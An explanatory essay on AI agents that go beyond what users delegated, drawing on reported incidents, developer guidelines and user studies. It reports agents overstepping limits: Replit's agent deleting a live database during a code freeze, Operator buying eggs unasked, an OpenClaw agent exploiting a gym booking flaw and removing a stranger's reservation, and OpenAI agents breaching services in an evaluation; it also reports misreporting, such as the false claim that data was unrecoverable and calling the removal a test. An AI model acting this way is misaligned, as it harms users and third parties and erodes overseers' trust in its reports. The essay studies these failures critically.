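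## Agents that go beyond what was delegated

When auto mode's classifier let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Agents can make the same mistake when they choose what to do. The scope of a task is the set of actions and resources the user has authorised for it. Users rarely spell it out, so an agent has to infer part of it from a sentence or two.

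### From a vague request to a deletion

Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and programmers keep some on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. Claude listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

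This took three guesses: that the user meant the shared branches, that the pattern matched what the user considered old, and that "clean up" meant "delete". If each guess independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73% (0.9³). Under the rule for when to ask, a question that costs the user $2 is worth asking if a wrong deletion would cost more than about $7. Showing the user a list of the branches to be deleted would let them check all three guesses at once.

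Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of, for example by deleting something in its way. An agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, perhaps because it assumes a shared resource is a test copy. Better information about the resource would prevent the honest mistake, but an overeager agent may already have it.

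Auto mode's classifier would block the branch deletion because it treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin spent 12 days building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was to change nothing. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

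It is unclear what the agent had inferred. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation, written afterwards, may not describe the real cause. The instruction was clear, but the agent could still change the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent obeyed it.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a backup was available. Replit's documentation described a way to roll back database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. A user who accepts a false report may give up on data that could easily be restored. Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data, and considered the cover-up worse than the deletion, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics,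 Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, though the app was only a demonstration. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company promised compensation. Replit had used one database for previews, testing and the live app. It then began to separate the live app's data from the data used for previews and testing, and Replit's *Development and production* now explains that a published app gets its own production database. NDTV reported that Replit was also working on a planning mode in which the agent could only chat.

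Separating the databases is the stronger remedy because it limits the damage even when an agent ignores an instruction. Lemkin had asked on X how anyone could do real work with a tool that "ignores all orders and deletes your database". But he kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements".

### Operator and the eggs

Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In early 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it bought a dozen eggs without asking him, for a total of $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

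Operator may have taken the address and the logins as signs that Fowler wanted to buy. But it needed the logins to compare prices, so they weren't evidence that he wanted to place an order. An agent with enough access to look something up often has enough access to act as well.

The eggs arrived, and Fowler paid for them. A user can often cancel an order like this, but only if they learn of it in time. If confirming a purchase takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, it is worth asking before placing a $31.43 order whenever the chance that the user doesn't want it exceeds about 0.3%.

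OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* had described another safeguard, handing control back to the user when Operator got stuck. That could not have helped here, because an agent can misread a request and carry it out without getting stuck.

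### The gym waiting list

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program he used with Anthropic's Claude, to book a popular morning class at his gym. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, told Andrew this had been a test, and reported that he was now third. When he asked it to undo the change, it said it couldn't, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

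By the standard in Anthropic's classifier, Andrew's question did not authorise any action. Calling the removal a test did not change its effect, because the agent ran it on a real person's booking.

The stranger whose reservation the agent deleted would have had to rejoin at the back of the list, and there is no sign that anyone told them what had happened, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. The rule for when to ask fails in such cases if it considers only harm to the user. Removing a stranger does the user no harm, so the rule would give the agent no reason to ask. Even if the agent had asked, a selfish user might have said yes.

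Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the software supplier, and IBTimes UK says the software now has one fewer weakness. The outlet reports no criminal charges and notes that the relevant Australian offences require proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew called the episode "a warning signal to use it responsibly", according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

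The day after the ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review what the agents do, particularly where other people could be affected. Most people would have thought booking a gym class was low-risk, so the advice to limit an agent's access is probably more useful than the advice to choose safe tasks.

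The details come mainly from Andrew, who has since deleted his blog post about the incident. The booking company told the ABC it did not discuss specific security matters, according to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System, Books Slot*.

### What developers ask for in writing

A 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, asks a model to work within a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, when it must check in, and the time or condition at which it must stop unless someone renews its permission.

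OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to keep side effects small and, where possible, reversible, for instance by backing up a file before editing it. It also tells them to confirm consequential steps with the user and to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. Replit's agent, which was not an OpenAI product, expressed no uncertainty when it told Lemkin that his data was gone.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be calibrated, conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. It acknowledges that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It also says that Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to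 be worth the delay.

Both documents would have ruled out the removal at the gym, where the agent ran on Claude. But the documents describe the companies' aims, which training may not achieve.

### Rules or judgement

The constitution also discusses whether to give a model fixed rules or rely on its judgement. Rules make behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to identify, and they make it harder to talk the model into behaving badly. Judgement can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, where following a rule rigidly might defeat its purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and accepts that this makes Claude less predictable, but it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties.

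Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule could affect its behaviour more broadly. If Anthropic trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs in other situations too.

The gym incident supports the case for judgement, because no user would think to forbid an agent from removing strangers from a waiting list, and no list of prohibitions could be complete. The egg purchase supports the case for rules. A user who knows that an agent always asks before spending money can give it a login and do something else, but a user who has to guess how it will interpret each request must keep watching.

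However, OpenAI already had a rule about confirming purchases, and Lemkin had declared a freeze. Both failed because they depended on the agent following them. A rule makes an agent predictable only if the agent obeys it reliably or other software enforces it. For example, a payment service that refuses any order without the user's approval would work no matter how the agent interpreted the request.

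Enforced rules therefore seem best for the few kinds of action that are easy to name and hard to undo, such as making payments, deleting shared data and sending messages to other people. The agent can use its judgement for the rest. These rules will still sometimes get in the way. For example, a user who asks an agent to empty a folder of temporary files doesn't want to confirm every deletion.

### The cost of asking too often

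Suppose an agent faces 100 choices in a day and has a 5% chance of guessing wrong on each. A wrong guess costs $10 on 90 of the choices and $1,000 on the other ten. If the agent asks the user instead, a careful answer takes $2 worth of the user's time and prevents the error. But if the agent asks about everything, the user may start to answer in a hurry. A hurried answer takes 50 cents' worth of time but catches only one error in five.

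| When the agent asks | Cost of answering | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 545 | 545 |
| Every time, with careful answers | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Every time, with hurried answers | 50 | 436 | 486 |
| Only on the ten serious choices, with careful answers | 20 | 45 | 65 |

When users answer in a hurry, asking every time is only slightly better than never asking. Asking only about the serious choices is by far the cheapest policy, but the agent must be able to recognise them. If it overlooks two of the ten, the expected cost rises by $96, to $161. An agent should therefore usually ask when it is unsure whether a choice is serious.

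### Students and the email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people react when an agent acts without asking. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each used OpenClaw for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. None had used OpenClaw or a similar agent before. They worked with made-up files and a test email account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

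| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*, which is regret that an agent did something the user would not have authorised, even if it did the work well. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

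The email is not a clear example of an agent exceeding its scope, because the task was to write and send it. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it but still thought a person should review it first. People may not know exactly what they want to authorise until they see the finished message, so a request to send an email may, at least the first time, mean that they want a draft to review.

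The quality of the email may also explain part of the drop in trust, since this task had the lowest success rating. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected the ratings too.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students cared more about whether an action was irreversible and visible to others than about the stakes. They describe the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet students rarely wanted the agent to ask first. But the agent only checked the files without submitting them, so the students still had the final decision. A fairer test would have had the agent submit the assignment.

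Eighteen students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 also rated it more capable, and none refused to use it again. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Fifteen wanted a better preview, which was the most popular safeguard. A single session can't show whether they would still read the previews after a month.

### What people want to delegate

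In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey had 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area. They rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

People were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51). Across all areas, they wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%.

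The result for communication can be consistent with the students' reaction to the email. The survey asked how much of the work people wanted an AI to do, and someone can want it to do all the writing but still want to press "send" themselves. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer such *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final say. Their count of written answers only partly supports this. About 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, but only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override its work. Some people may have taken that right for granted, since they were asked only how they wanted the AI to do the task.

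Trust was closely related to willingness to delegate. After the researchers accounted for other factors, people who rated their trust in the AI one point higher on a five-point scale rated how much of the task they wanted it to do about half a point higher. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate more of it. These are correlations within one survey, so they don't show that a breach of trust would reduce delegation by the same amount.

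People also seem more willing to delegate to an AI when they can approve or reverse its actions. An Okta survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, found that 37% of North American consumers were ready to let an AI decide and act for them, even on routine matters. For most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. Okta sells software for managing logins and permissions, so it benefits from such findings.

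The Indian Express describes research in which people were most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. They saw agents with too little autonomy as less useful, and felt less in control when agents had too much.

### What it costs developers

Developers can lose customers when people distrust their systems. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people would pay a median of $5 a month to automate a task, and in 31% of ratings they would pay nothing. Each extra point of trust was associated with 52% higher odds of being willing to pay something. Among people who would pay, trust was not significantly related to the amount.

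A serious incident can also damage a developer's reputation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber-security evaluation. OpenAI later found that they had breached four other services, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). Fortune expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when the company went public. Lemkin's return to Replit suggests that customers may forgive a developer that fixes the problem, but the owners of the breached services had never chosen to use OpenAI's agents.
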